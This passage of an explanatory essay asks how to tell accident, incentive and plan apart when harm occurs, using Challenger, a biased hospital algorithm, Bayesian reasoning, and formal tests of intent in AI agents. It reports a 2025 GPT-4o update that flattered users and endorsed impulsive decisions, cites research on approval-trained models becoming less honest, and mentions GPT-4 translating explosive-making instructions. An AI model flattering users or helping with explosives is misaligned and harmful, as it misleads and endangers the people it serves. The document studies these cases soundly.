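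Pressure plays a large part in this account, so it overlaps with incentive explanations. But an incentive explanation could hold even if the managers had privately thought the shuttle was unsafe and kept quiet to protect their careers, while Vaughan's requires them to have thought it was safe enough. One piece of evidence for her view is that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had previously obtained a two-month delay to another launch, so NASA evidently did stop for dangers it recognised.

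Vaughan also concluded that dismissing people would not prevent another accident, because the decisions had stayed the same while the staff changed. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights too. A few days after the accident, Vaughan recounts, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and doubted that it was the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." The board that investigated Columbia largely agreed with Vaughan about both disasters, but its agreement is not independent support, because she worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*.

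### Does drift let the managers off?

When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly, who had fought hardest against the launch, objected to her interpretation. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, took this complaint further and attacked Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch. He thought the word "mistake" suited someone who presses the wrong button, not people who launch over their engineers' objections. Thiokol's joint had ranked last of four designs on engineering grounds. NASA had chosen a shuttle with no means of escape and had not told the crew about the O-rings. Vaughan had also written that top officials purposefully weakened the agency's safety system. Allinson argued that if managers were following the rules when they kept the teleconference dispute from their superiors, they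 should have broken them. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch had they known.

Two of Allinson's arguments are especially strong. The first comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission. Engineers had taken comfort that the erosion went only a third of the way through the ring, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The second argument is about the burden of proof. The night before the launch, NASA expected the engineers to show that launching was unsafe, but Allinson thought those who wanted to launch should have had to show it was safe.

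He overstates his case in places. He writes that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against flying, whereas Vaughan counts only seven opponents among fifteen. He also calls the disaster avoidable as if this refuted her, but accidents are often avoidable. Perrow agreed that Challenger was avoidable and did not count it as a normal accident.

In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) found most of Vaughan's case persuasive but objected that she often argued there was no wrongdoing because people followed the rules. People can follow rules while knowing that the result is dangerous. Vaughan also had less access to Thiokol than to NASA. The Thiokol engineers' recommendation not to launch was extremely unusual, so they may have been more worried beforehand than the records show.

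A verdict of accident can also serve the people in charge, though this broader criticism is not aimed at Vaughan. Dekker and Nyce (2013) argue in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* that whoever has the power to describe an accident can protect their own position. After two Boeing 737 crashes, the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal. The rudder's control units turned out to need a very expensive repair, and such crashes stopped after it was made. Dekker and Nyce also quote the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that talk of "culture" can obscure the different interests inside an organisation.

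Vaughan's evidence is good enough to reject the claim that managers knowingly broke the rules, but not to clear them of recklessness on the night before the launch. Boisjoly and his colleagues had the same training and worked in the same culture as the engineers who favoured launching, yet they still saw the danger. They explained it on the call, so everyone there had heard the warning.

### The wrong target

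American hospitals use software to pick out patients who need extra help, such as more appointments and a nurse to coordinate their care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of one widely used program, based on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The program did not use race, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Among patients with the score at which the program enrolled people automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

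The program worked as designed. It predicted how much each patient would cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. Its designers used cost as a stand-in for need, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The program therefore underestimated the needs of patients who received less care.

Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new versions on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The program's maker then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that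 combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

This experiment changed only the target, and most of the harm went away, so it identifies the cause far more precisely than anything in the Challenger archive. It is weaker evidence about motive. Cost was an easy target to choose because insurers' records already contain it, and an attractive one because hospitals and insurers run these programmes partly to save money. Accident is still the better explanation, since the buyers wanted to find patients whose illness would become serious and expensive, and missing sick people did not help them do that. The maker's willingness to test a fix also supports this explanation, though a company facing publication in *Science* has other reasons to cooperate.

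### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, encouraged users' anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had made several changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway on the strength of the test and trial results, and later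 called this the wrong decision.

On this account, several changes that looked harmless interacted badly, somewhat as Perrow described. The case also resembles the Challenger teleconference, where people who were worried but had no figures to support them lost the argument to people following a procedure. OpenAI said that in future such worries could block a release even when the figures looked good.

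The rival reading is that the result was unsurprising, because people enjoy agreement and a model trained partly on their approval will learn to agree with them. Researchers led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. El and Zou's later experiment, in which models trained on an audience's votes mostly became less honest, fits this pattern. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery, and its post acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

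Both readings can be true. The approval signal probably explains why the model moved towards flattery rather than rudeness, and the missing test explains why OpenAI released it anyway. The withdrawal within days is evidence against a plan, since a company that wanted this much flattery would have had little reason to give it up so quickly. The public ridicule would have been hard to ignore, though. The withdrawal also doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careless, and the families who later sued over GPT-4o's conduct say that it was worse than careless. A company that knows of a risk and writes a rule against it but doesn't test for it has made an error that it can't blame on ignorance.

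### When a reported error stays in place

The main objection to the accident view is that it explains how harm begins better than why it continues. When an error has been reported and people choose to leave it in place, as the insurer's committee did, it is no longer an accident.

To date the change, an investigator needs a record of when the warning arrived, whether it reached someone with the authority to act, whether that person understood it, and what they did next. The harm is still an accident if the team pauses the model while it checks the warning, but not if the team asks how much the repair would cost in lost savings and then drops the matter. For hospitals that bought the health-risk program, publication in October 2019 is a reasonable starting date if they knew which program the study had examined. For OpenAI, the testers' remarks before the release are a weaker marker than the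 users' complaints after it, because "slightly off" doesn't identify the problem.

Drift makes it hard to find the date when harm stopped being an accident. NASA answered every O-ring report with a signed analysis, and each answer made the next report seem less alarming. An investigator should look for the standard that people set before the trouble began, and for the moment when somebody compared it with current practice. Suppose the insurer's team agreed at the start to withdraw the model if it refused more than 3% of valid claims. Two years later the figure is 9%, and the team accepts it because last quarter's was 8%. The team has drifted, possibly without anybody noticing how far. If an auditor then shows them the original 3% limit and they approve 9% again, the harm that follows is no longer an accident.

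## How likely a plan is before the evidence is in

On the first day at the insurer, an investigator knows only that valid claims are going unpaid. The investigator hasn't yet seen the auditor's warning or the original 3% limit, if they exist. People who hold the four views would already disagree about the likely cause, because they start with different odds for each explanation. Those odds affect how they read every later document.

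### Hanlon's razor as a claim about odds

The best-known advice on starting odds is Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon’s Razor*, knew of no earlier philosophical or scientific work that examined it directly. They take "malice" to include prejudice and unwarranted self-interest as well as spite, and "stupidity" to include bad information and momentary lapses by intelligent people. They limit the rule to cases where both explanations are plausible.

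The razor combines two claims about probability. The first is that error is much more common than malice. The second is that when both would explain the evidence about equally well, the evidence hardly changes those odds, so error remains the more likely explanation.

Ballantyne and Ditto doubt that the first claim holds everywhere. Pol Pot's crimes in Cambodia came from malice, and Richard Nixon's order to break into the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist was plausibly both stupid and malicious. They also point out that people who know about the razor can exploit it by pretending to be incompetent. An insurer that blames a technical fault may be telling the truth, but one that planned the harm would probably give the same explanation.

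The second claim is no longer enough to support the error explanation when harm is repeated, profitable or concealed, because error may then explain the evidence much less well. Suppose an insurer makes ten unrelated errors and all ten save it money. If honest errors were as likely to cost money as to save it, all ten would save money about once in a thousand times. But an investigator should count separate causes rather than refusals, because the contractor's mislabelled claims were a single error that led to thousands of refusals. The firm may also have corrected the errors that cost it money, leaving only the ten that saved it money.

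Ruling out stupidity doesn't establish malice, because incentives can also explain harm and need a separate estimate of how likely they are. A clerk who asks for needless documents to earn a bonus isn't confused, but may have no wish for any patient to go unpaid.

### Working out the odds at the insurer

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine starting probabilities with evidence. The investigator multiplies each explanation's starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then divides by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

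Suppose the investigator first learns that the insurer profited from the refusals, and later learns that a data scientist had warned about them in writing. A manager had shelved the warning and told staff not to write about it. All numbers here are illustrative.

| | Plan | Incentives | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of a profit under each explanation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
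| Probability after learning of the profit | 12% | 69% | 19% |
| Chance of the shelved warning and the order to keep quiet | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability after learning of both | 49% | 49% | 1% |

For the first step, the products are 0.09 for a plan, 0.54 for incentives and 0.15 for an accident. They add up to 0.78, so the probability of a plan is 0.09 divided by 0.78, or about 12%. The profit barely changes the odds of a plan, while the shelved warning roughly quadruples them. Together they almost rule out an accident, but a plan is still no more likely than incentives.

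Someone else could accept every figure for the evidence, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still reach a different conclusion by starting with different probabilities. A sceptic who starts by giving a plan a 1% chance, incentives 66% and accident 33% ends up giving a plan about 8%. Someone who expects plots, and starts with 40%, 40% and 20%, ends up giving a plan about 85%.

Strong enough evidence would bring their estimates closer together. Suppose the investigator then finds an email asking for a threshold that valid claims will fail, and such an email is 100 times as likely if there was a plan as under either alternative. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 90%, and the other person's to more than 99%.

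An investigator can easily misuse this method by counting the same evidence twice. If three newspapers quote one leaked email, the investigator has one piece of evidence. The investigator also has to take the first piece of evidence into account when estimating how likely the second is. For example, a forecast of the savings adds little if everyone already knows that the insurer saved the money and that it forecasts everything.

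### Why concealment counts for more than profit

Asking who benefits is a good way to find suspects, but it does little to show which of them planned anything. In the example, a profit is equally likely under a plan and under incentives, so it doesn't help us choose between them. It is evidence only against accident, and weak evidence, because many accidents save somebody money. Almost any large event benefits someone, and an investigator who looks for a beneficiary afterwards will usually find one.

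A benefit is better evidence of a plan when it would be surprising without one. Suppose an executive bet against the shares of a nursing-home chain a week before the model began refusing claims from the chain's patients. Bonuses and bad labels would explain the refusals but not the timing of the bet.

Concealment is strong evidence of a plan because plans lead to it much more often than incentives or accidents do. Planners who expect punishment need to hide what they are doing. Clerks who are working toward a bonus have less reason to hide a practice that everyone around them considers normal, and people can't hide an error they haven't noticed.

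People also keep quiet for innocent reasons. Lawyers often tell staff to stop writing about a dispute once a lawsuit begins, because the other side may demand their emails. A company may be protecting patients' medical details or keeping its methods from competitors. A manager may also hide an honest mistake out of embarrassment or fear of losing their job. That isn't innocent, but it also isn't evidence that anyone planned the harm from the start.

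Suppose the order at the insurer came from its lawyers a week after a patient sued. The probability of such an order might then be 0.6 if the harm was planned, 0.3 if it came from incentives and 0.2 if it was an accident. With those figures, the probability of a plan is about 22% instead of 49%.

An investigator can often separate these motives by asking when people began to hide something, and from whom. An order to keep quiet is harder to explain innocently if it came before any complaint than if it came the week after a lawsuit. It is normal business to keep a warning from competitors, but not from the company's own medical director. It also matters whether anyone fixed the problem, because a manager who quietly corrects the model to avoid embarrassment has behaved very differently from one who hides the warning and leaves the model running.

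### What counts of past incidents can and can't supply

The 10% starting probability of a plan was an assumption. The base rate, meaning the share of similar cases that turn out to involve a plan, would be a better starting point.

Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorted a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Errors, malfunctions or biased output contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, the harm appeared intentional, but outsiders couldn't tell whether somebody had built a system to cause it or misused an existing one. She classified most of the 200 incidents as unintentional, but she counted doubtful cases as unintentional, which favours that result.

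The share of intentional harm is higher in a larger, automated count. A language model classified 988 incidents for the AI Incident Database, labelling 560 (57%) unintentional, 416 (42%) intentional, and 12 unclear or mixed. "Intentional" here means that the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it can include foreseen side effects. Only 283 incidents were classified under "malicious actors and misuse", so at least 133 of the intentional ones were in other categories.

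The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check on this kind of automated sorting. Two expert reviewers classified ten incidents separately and then agreed on final answers. On questions about cause, including intent, all eight language models tested matched the final answers more often than the reviewers had initially agreed with each other. The result is encouraging, but ten incidents are too few to show how well the models handle borderline cases.

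According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents. Scammers with better tools probably caused much of the rise in intentional harm.

We therefore shouldn't replace the insurer's 10% with 42%. Cases of criminals cloning voices to rob pensioners are little evidence of how often managers plot against their own customers. Hoffmann discusses some closer comparisons. The online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India allegedly rigged search results to favour their own products, which she classes as intentional. Starbucks used scheduling software that saved the company money but left workers with unpredictable hours, which she classes as unintentional. The Starbucks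 case looks like the result of incentives, so we can't use a count with only two categories to divide the remaining 90% between incentives and accident.

The database also depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories to ones about badly set thresholds. It leaves out harms that don't occur as separate events, and a well-hidden plot may appear in it as an accident or not at all. Completed investigations of other insurers, in which someone had read the internal records, would give a more useful base rate for the insurer. That rate would probably still overstate how common plans are, because regulators tend to investigate companies that already look suspicious. An AI model's own motives need a separate base rate, since investigators have found benign explanations for some alarming behaviour.

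### How long a secret lasts

Any count of known plots misses those that are still secret. Keeley argued that large organisations rarely keep big secrets, and Grimes (2016) tried to quantify that claim in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*.

In his model, N people know a secret, and each has the same small chance p of revealing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. One leak is enough to end the conspiracy, and outsiders never discover it by themselves. If N stays constant, the probability that the secret is out after t years is

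L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
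|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate, which favors the conspirators. If the moon landings had been a hoax known to all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, the model gives a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. To keep the risk of exposure below 5%, a plot could include at most about 2,500 people for five years, 500 for 25 years, or 125 for a century.

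In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017), Robbins objected that three cases were too few and that the numbers of people were guesswork. The article also identified a calculus error. In some of the original graphs, the probability that a secret had come out fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the equation and said that his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. Robbins agreed that the error made little difference to them.

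The guesses about how many people know the secret matter more. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) argues that most employees of a large institution would know nothing about a plot inside it, and suggests that a few hundred people might have been enough to fake the moon landings. With 300 people and the same leak rate, the model gives a 95% chance of exposure after about 2,400 years instead of 3.7. But that leak rate assumes that the NSA's whole staff knew about PRISM. If only 300 of them knew, each was about 100 times as likely to leak, and a 300-person moon hoax would reach a 95% chance of exposure in about 26 years. The model can therefore support very different conclusions depending on who is counted as knowing the secret.

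Hagen also objected that the sample contains only plots that came to light, which would make secrets look less durable than they are. Grimes agreed that this was possible but thought his other assumptions more than offset it. Nobody can check whether he is right, because that would require data on plots that are still secret.

A leak may not end a plot, either. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, had also complained several times before anyone acted. An investigator should therefore look for ignored complaints at the insurer before concluding that nobody talked.

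In the model, a plan known to five managers has a 0.02% chance of being exposed within ten years at the lowest leak rate, and about a 1.2% chance at the highest. Both figures seem too low for real offices, and the sample included no plots of that size, but the comparison with large plots is still useful. At the lowest rate, a plot known to 30,000 employees would stay secret for ten years only about a third of the time. The lack of a leak is therefore fair evidence against a plan the whole company understood, but weak evidence against one known to only five managers.

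### How people judge intent

Investigators rarely calculate any of this, and their intuitions may favour one explanation before they begin. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people see every action as intentional by default and need extra thought to see it as an accident. In one of her three studies, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and judged each action deliberate or accidental. Those who had to answer quickly judged significantly more of them deliberate. In another study, people who had judged whether 12 actions were intentional later remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had judged whether the actions were pleasant. Rosset took the three studies together as evidence of an implicit bias towards intent.

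Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes and Sandry, 2012) found no effect of time pressure, and its participants were faster and more consistent when they judged actions unintentional. *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore, 2024) reported two experiments that placed extra demands on people's working memory. If seeing accidents takes extra mental effort, these demands should have produced more judgements of intent, but they had no effect. A general bias towards seeing intent is therefore not well established.

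The evidence is stronger that people see more intent in side effects when they are bad. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme, and the harm follows. About 82% of participants said he had harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman's attitude was the same in both versions. Many Labs 2, a large international replication project, found the same pattern in 2018.

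According to research cited by Ballantyne and Ditto, people also tend to attribute self-interest and other bad motives to those who disagree with them, especially if they care strongly about the issue. This tendency is the best argument for using Hanlon's razor as a correction, though they note that nobody has shown how well the razor works.

Algorithms can shift people's judgement in the opposite direction. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged, and less likely to hold the company legally liable, when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. The main reason was that participants saw the algorithm as less prejudiced. They were right that software doesn't dislike women, but somebody had chosen the software and could have tested it.

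Both effects could apply at the insurer. A patient's family who read that a manager "doesn't care" about the refusals may conclude too quickly that the manager wanted claims refused. If they read only that "the model" refused the claim, they may not ask who set its threshold. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

An investigator can check for each effect by changing one detail of the case. To test for Knobe's effect, the investigator can imagine that the model had wrongly paid thousands of invalid claims, and that the manager had known and not cared. If the investigator wouldn't call that deliberate generosity, the manager's indifference isn't enough to call the refusals deliberate. To test for the effect that Bigman's team found, the investigator can imagine that a clerk had refused the same claims by following a written list of rules, in which case most people would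 want to know who wrote the list.

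## Whether behaviour alone can reveal a goal

Suppose the investigator corrects for both effects and also has a complete list of what the insurer would do with any claim in any circumstances, which no real investigator has. The investigator still could not tell from the list what the insurer wants. A chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it, and the moves could be the same in both cases. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which several explanations fit the same observations equally well.

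### One record, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how general the problem is while studying how an AI system could learn people's preferences by watching them. They treated behaviour as the product of a goal and a method, meaning whatever turns the goal into actions, including the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because one can always imagine a method that produces that behaviour whatever the goal is.

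At the insurer, all of these accounts predict the same decision on every claim:

| What the insurer wants | Its method |
|---|---|
| To leave valid claims unpaid | It finds the best way to do so |
| To pay valid claims | It reliably finds the worst way to do so |
| Nothing at all | It follows a fixed list of responses |
| To make exactly the decisions it makes | It does whatever it wants at each moment |

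An AI system that refuses every claim might want to refuse them, which would suggest a plan, or it might want to pay them and always fail, which would be an extreme kind of accident. No one could tell which was true from the record of decisions alone, however long it was.

Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate each account, and found that it doesn't help. It can't separate a goal from its opposite, because changing "wants refusals and chooses well" into "wants payments and chooses badly" takes little more than two minus signs. It also favours the silliest accounts. Any account has to reproduce the insurer's decisions, and "it wants to do exactly what it does" adds almost nothing to a list of them. A sensible account also has to record where the insurer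 goes wrong and by how much, which makes it longer. (They argued for this last step without proving it, and their results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that makes any chosen account short.)

Dennett's test for a real pattern also relies on short descriptions, so it too can show that the insurer's refusals follow a rule, but not whether the rule comes from an aim or a fault.

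### What observers have to assume

People constantly judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They called these *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Most of us assume that a chess player who enters tournaments wants to win. We also assume that a weak player makes more mistakes in complicated positions and rarely misses an obvious checkmate. A player who always plays the worst move is probably trying to lose, because finding that move every time takes about as much skill as always finding the best one.

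An investigator can make the same assumption about the insurer. If the refusals are honest mistakes by its reviewers, they should be most common in complicated claims, such as those with rare conditions or incomplete records. If the reviewers mostly refuse simple, expensive claims and handle complicated, cheap ones well, incompetence is a poor explanation. This reasoning works less well for software, because a model that learned from bad labels may refuse claims that any clerk would find easy.

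Observers don't all make the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Similarly, a company's behaviour may look planned to an investigator who thinks large companies usually get what they want, but muddled to someone who has worked in a badly run claims office.

When an agent's actions fit more than one goal, looking inside the agent can sometimes show which goal it has. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the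 better hand. If Alice were a computer program, its code would show whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose.

This works only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean, and the same is true of the words in a company's records. An email about tightening the threshold "to catch fraud" is evidence against a plan if the staff used "fraud" to mean fraud, but not if they usually called any expensive claim "fraud".

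### Would the insurer still have done it?

Investigators who can't see inside an agent can still ask what it would have done in a different situation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intent on this *counterfactual test*. Under this definition, an agent intended a result of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to bring about the same result.

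In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

Suppose the insurer is choosing between a strict model, worth $95 million a year to it, and a careful model, worth $80 million. The strict model refuses many valid claims that the careful one would pay. Whether the insurer intends those refusals depends on where the extra $15 million comes from. It might come from the unpaid claims. Or it might come from the strict model needing fewer staff, if an employer pays the claims and the insurer only processes them. In that case, the refusals save the insurer nothing and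 cost it $5 million in complaints.

| Value to the insurer, in millions of dollars | Savings come from refusals | Savings come from fewer staff |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 80 | 80 |
| Strict model | 80 + 15 = 95 | 80 + 20 − 5 = 95 |
| Careful model, if the same refusals were certain to happen anyway | 80 + 15 = 95 | 80 − 5 = 75 |
| The refusals were | an intended means | a side effect |

If the insurer saves money through refusals, it has no reason to prefer the strict model once those refusals are guaranteed. If it saves money by employing fewer staff, guaranteeing the refusals only makes the careful model worse.

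Motives are often mixed. Suppose $9 million of the difference comes from unpaid claims and $6 million from lower wages. Guaranteeing the refusals alone lifts the careful model to 89, which is not enough, but guaranteeing both savings lifts it to 95. Ward and colleagues look for a set of results that closes the gap and contains nothing unnecessary, and they treat everything in that set as intended. This is roughly the standard in *Feeney*, where the harm need only be part of the reason. If the refusals were worth only $1 million and the wages $14 million, the insurer would have bought the strict model for the wages alone, but under this definition it still intended the refusals.

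The investigator has to use the figures the managers believed when they bought the model. If they expected to save on wages, the refusals were a side effect of their choice, even if the accounts later show that nearly all the money came from unpaid claims. Forecasts made before the purchase are therefore better evidence of why they bought the model than later results. Once the managers have seen the accounts, keeping the model is a new choice, and the investigator has to run the test again.

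### Testing intent from outside

Outsiders seldom have such figures, so Ward and colleagues also defined intent by behaviour alone. A tester makes a result certain and watches whether the agent changes what it does. By this definition, the agent intended the result if its behaviour changes.

Researchers tested for intention in agents that others had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the right, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent had trained with coins in many places, and it changed its route to collect them. In the original levels, both agents would have appeared equally intent on getting the coin.

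The test gave a strange result for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user already knew. But the added sentence probably also alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, which is a likelier explanation for the refusal.

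A regulator testing the insurer could run into the same problem. It can't guarantee refusals without harming patients, but it could guarantee the savings on claims by reimbursing the insurer for the extra valid claims it would pay under the careful model, plus a small bonus. The insurer should then switch if it chose the strict model to save on claims, but not if its aim was to save on wages. However, the insurer would learn from the offer that the regulator is watching, and may switch just to look good.

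Ward and colleagues proved that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition if the agent responds to every change in the best possible way and drops an action as soon as the action has no advantage left. Both conditions are assumptions about the agent's method, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot establish such assumptions. For example, if nobody at the insurer reads the regulator's letter, the company will keep the strict model whatever its original reasons were.

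Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition also covers a very broad range of systems, because many things adapt when circumstances change. A claims desk whose clerks each respond to their own bonus could meet the definition even though none of them wants valid claims refused.

### Scoring an agent against chance, and against its best and worst

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure of how strongly an agent pursues a goal, based on Dennett's intentional stance. They measure how much better an observer can predict the agent by assuming that it pursues that goal than by guessing at random.

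Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it heads for the cheese with probability q, its score is

ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, and one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Comparing an agent with chance avoids one of the problems with Beer's slogan. The cancer hospital does far better than it would if its doctors chose treatments at random, which is good reason to think it is trying to cure everyone.

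However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements just as well. For the same reason, an insurer that pays 90% of valid claims scores 0.37 for the goal of paying them and 0.37 for the goal of refusing them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could be made negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. The sign would show whether the agent's behaviour favours the goal or works against it, but someone could still object that the agent is trying hard to achieve the goal and failing.

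Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, instead compares the agent with the best and worst it could have done, using an "intention quotient" that first appeared in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023):

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Here P is the probability that the agent brings about the result. P_max is the probability if it did everything possible to bring the result about, and P_min is the probability if it did everything possible to avoid it. The gap between P_max and P_min, which Cano Córdoba calls *agency*, measures how much the agent's choices could change the probability of the result.

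The thesis tests this on a simulated crash in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at a crossing where a parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. The car's quotient for hitting the pedestrian was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, meaning no driver could have changed the outcome much. The crash was therefore weak evidence of intent. Cano Córdoba then varied the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution to create similar situations where the driver's choices mattered more. A quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intent and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, as long as agency averaged at least 0.5.

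| Driver | Situations examined | Intention quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
| Reckless, ignoring the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | No conclusion |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | Evidence against intent |

It is encouraging that the method recovered intentions Cano Córdoba had programmed in, though it did so in one small simulated street. The reckless driver's middling score also makes sense, since a reckless driver neither seeks the harm nor takes care to avoid it.

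But a fault can produce as high a score as an intention. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h speed limits as 80. By this measure the car would appear to speed on purpose, although its goal is to obey the signs. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users the fault is "functionally equivalent" to deliberate speeding. This is fair as a point about danger, but it doesn't help anyone choose the remedy, which is to make the car read signs correctly. An insurer's model that refuses valid claims because of bad labels could also get a high score.

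The score depends heavily on which alternatives the investigator considers. Suppose the insurer leaves 9% of valid claims unpaid, and the most careful insurer possible would leave 2% unpaid. If the alternatives include an insurer that pays nobody, the score is 7/98, or about 0.07. If they include only insurers that could keep their licences, which can leave at most 10% unpaid, the score is 7/8, or about 0.88. The same conduct looks innocent on the first comparison and deliberate on the second. Cano Córdoba had to make a similar choice, and excluded drivers who stop the car when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres.

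### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and somebody has to choose the model.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are technical puzzles. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, so a mouse that seeks the black hole behaves just like one that wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that their measure gives zero for any outcome the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this result applies to the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

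A harder problem is how precisely to describe the goal, because the same record of behaviour can fit several descriptions. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. The insurer may want to refuse valid claims, to refuse expensive ones or to stay within its budget.

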